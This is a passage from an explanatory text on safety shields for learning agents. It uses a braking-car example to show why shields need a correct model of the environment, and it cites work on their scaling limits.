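metres to stop. A gate that refuses only actions that would cause a collision within the next tenth of a second will intervene about two metres from the obstacle. Withholding the command doesn't help either, because the car keeps moving.

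Engineers therefore use shields, which replace an action with a safe one if the original would leave no safe way to continue. The shield would make this car start braking at least 40 metres before the obstacle. Calculating that distance requires a correct model of the brakes and the road. On ice, where the car might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, the stopping distance is 200 metres, and a shield designed for a dry road would let the car crash.

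In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) argues that shields and similar methods either need an accurate model of the safety-related parts of the environment, need its full dynamics, or do not scale to large problems. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated shielding mainly in small environments with a limited number of distinct states. A shield can ensure safety regardless of how the policy was trained only where the shield's model of the environment is correct.
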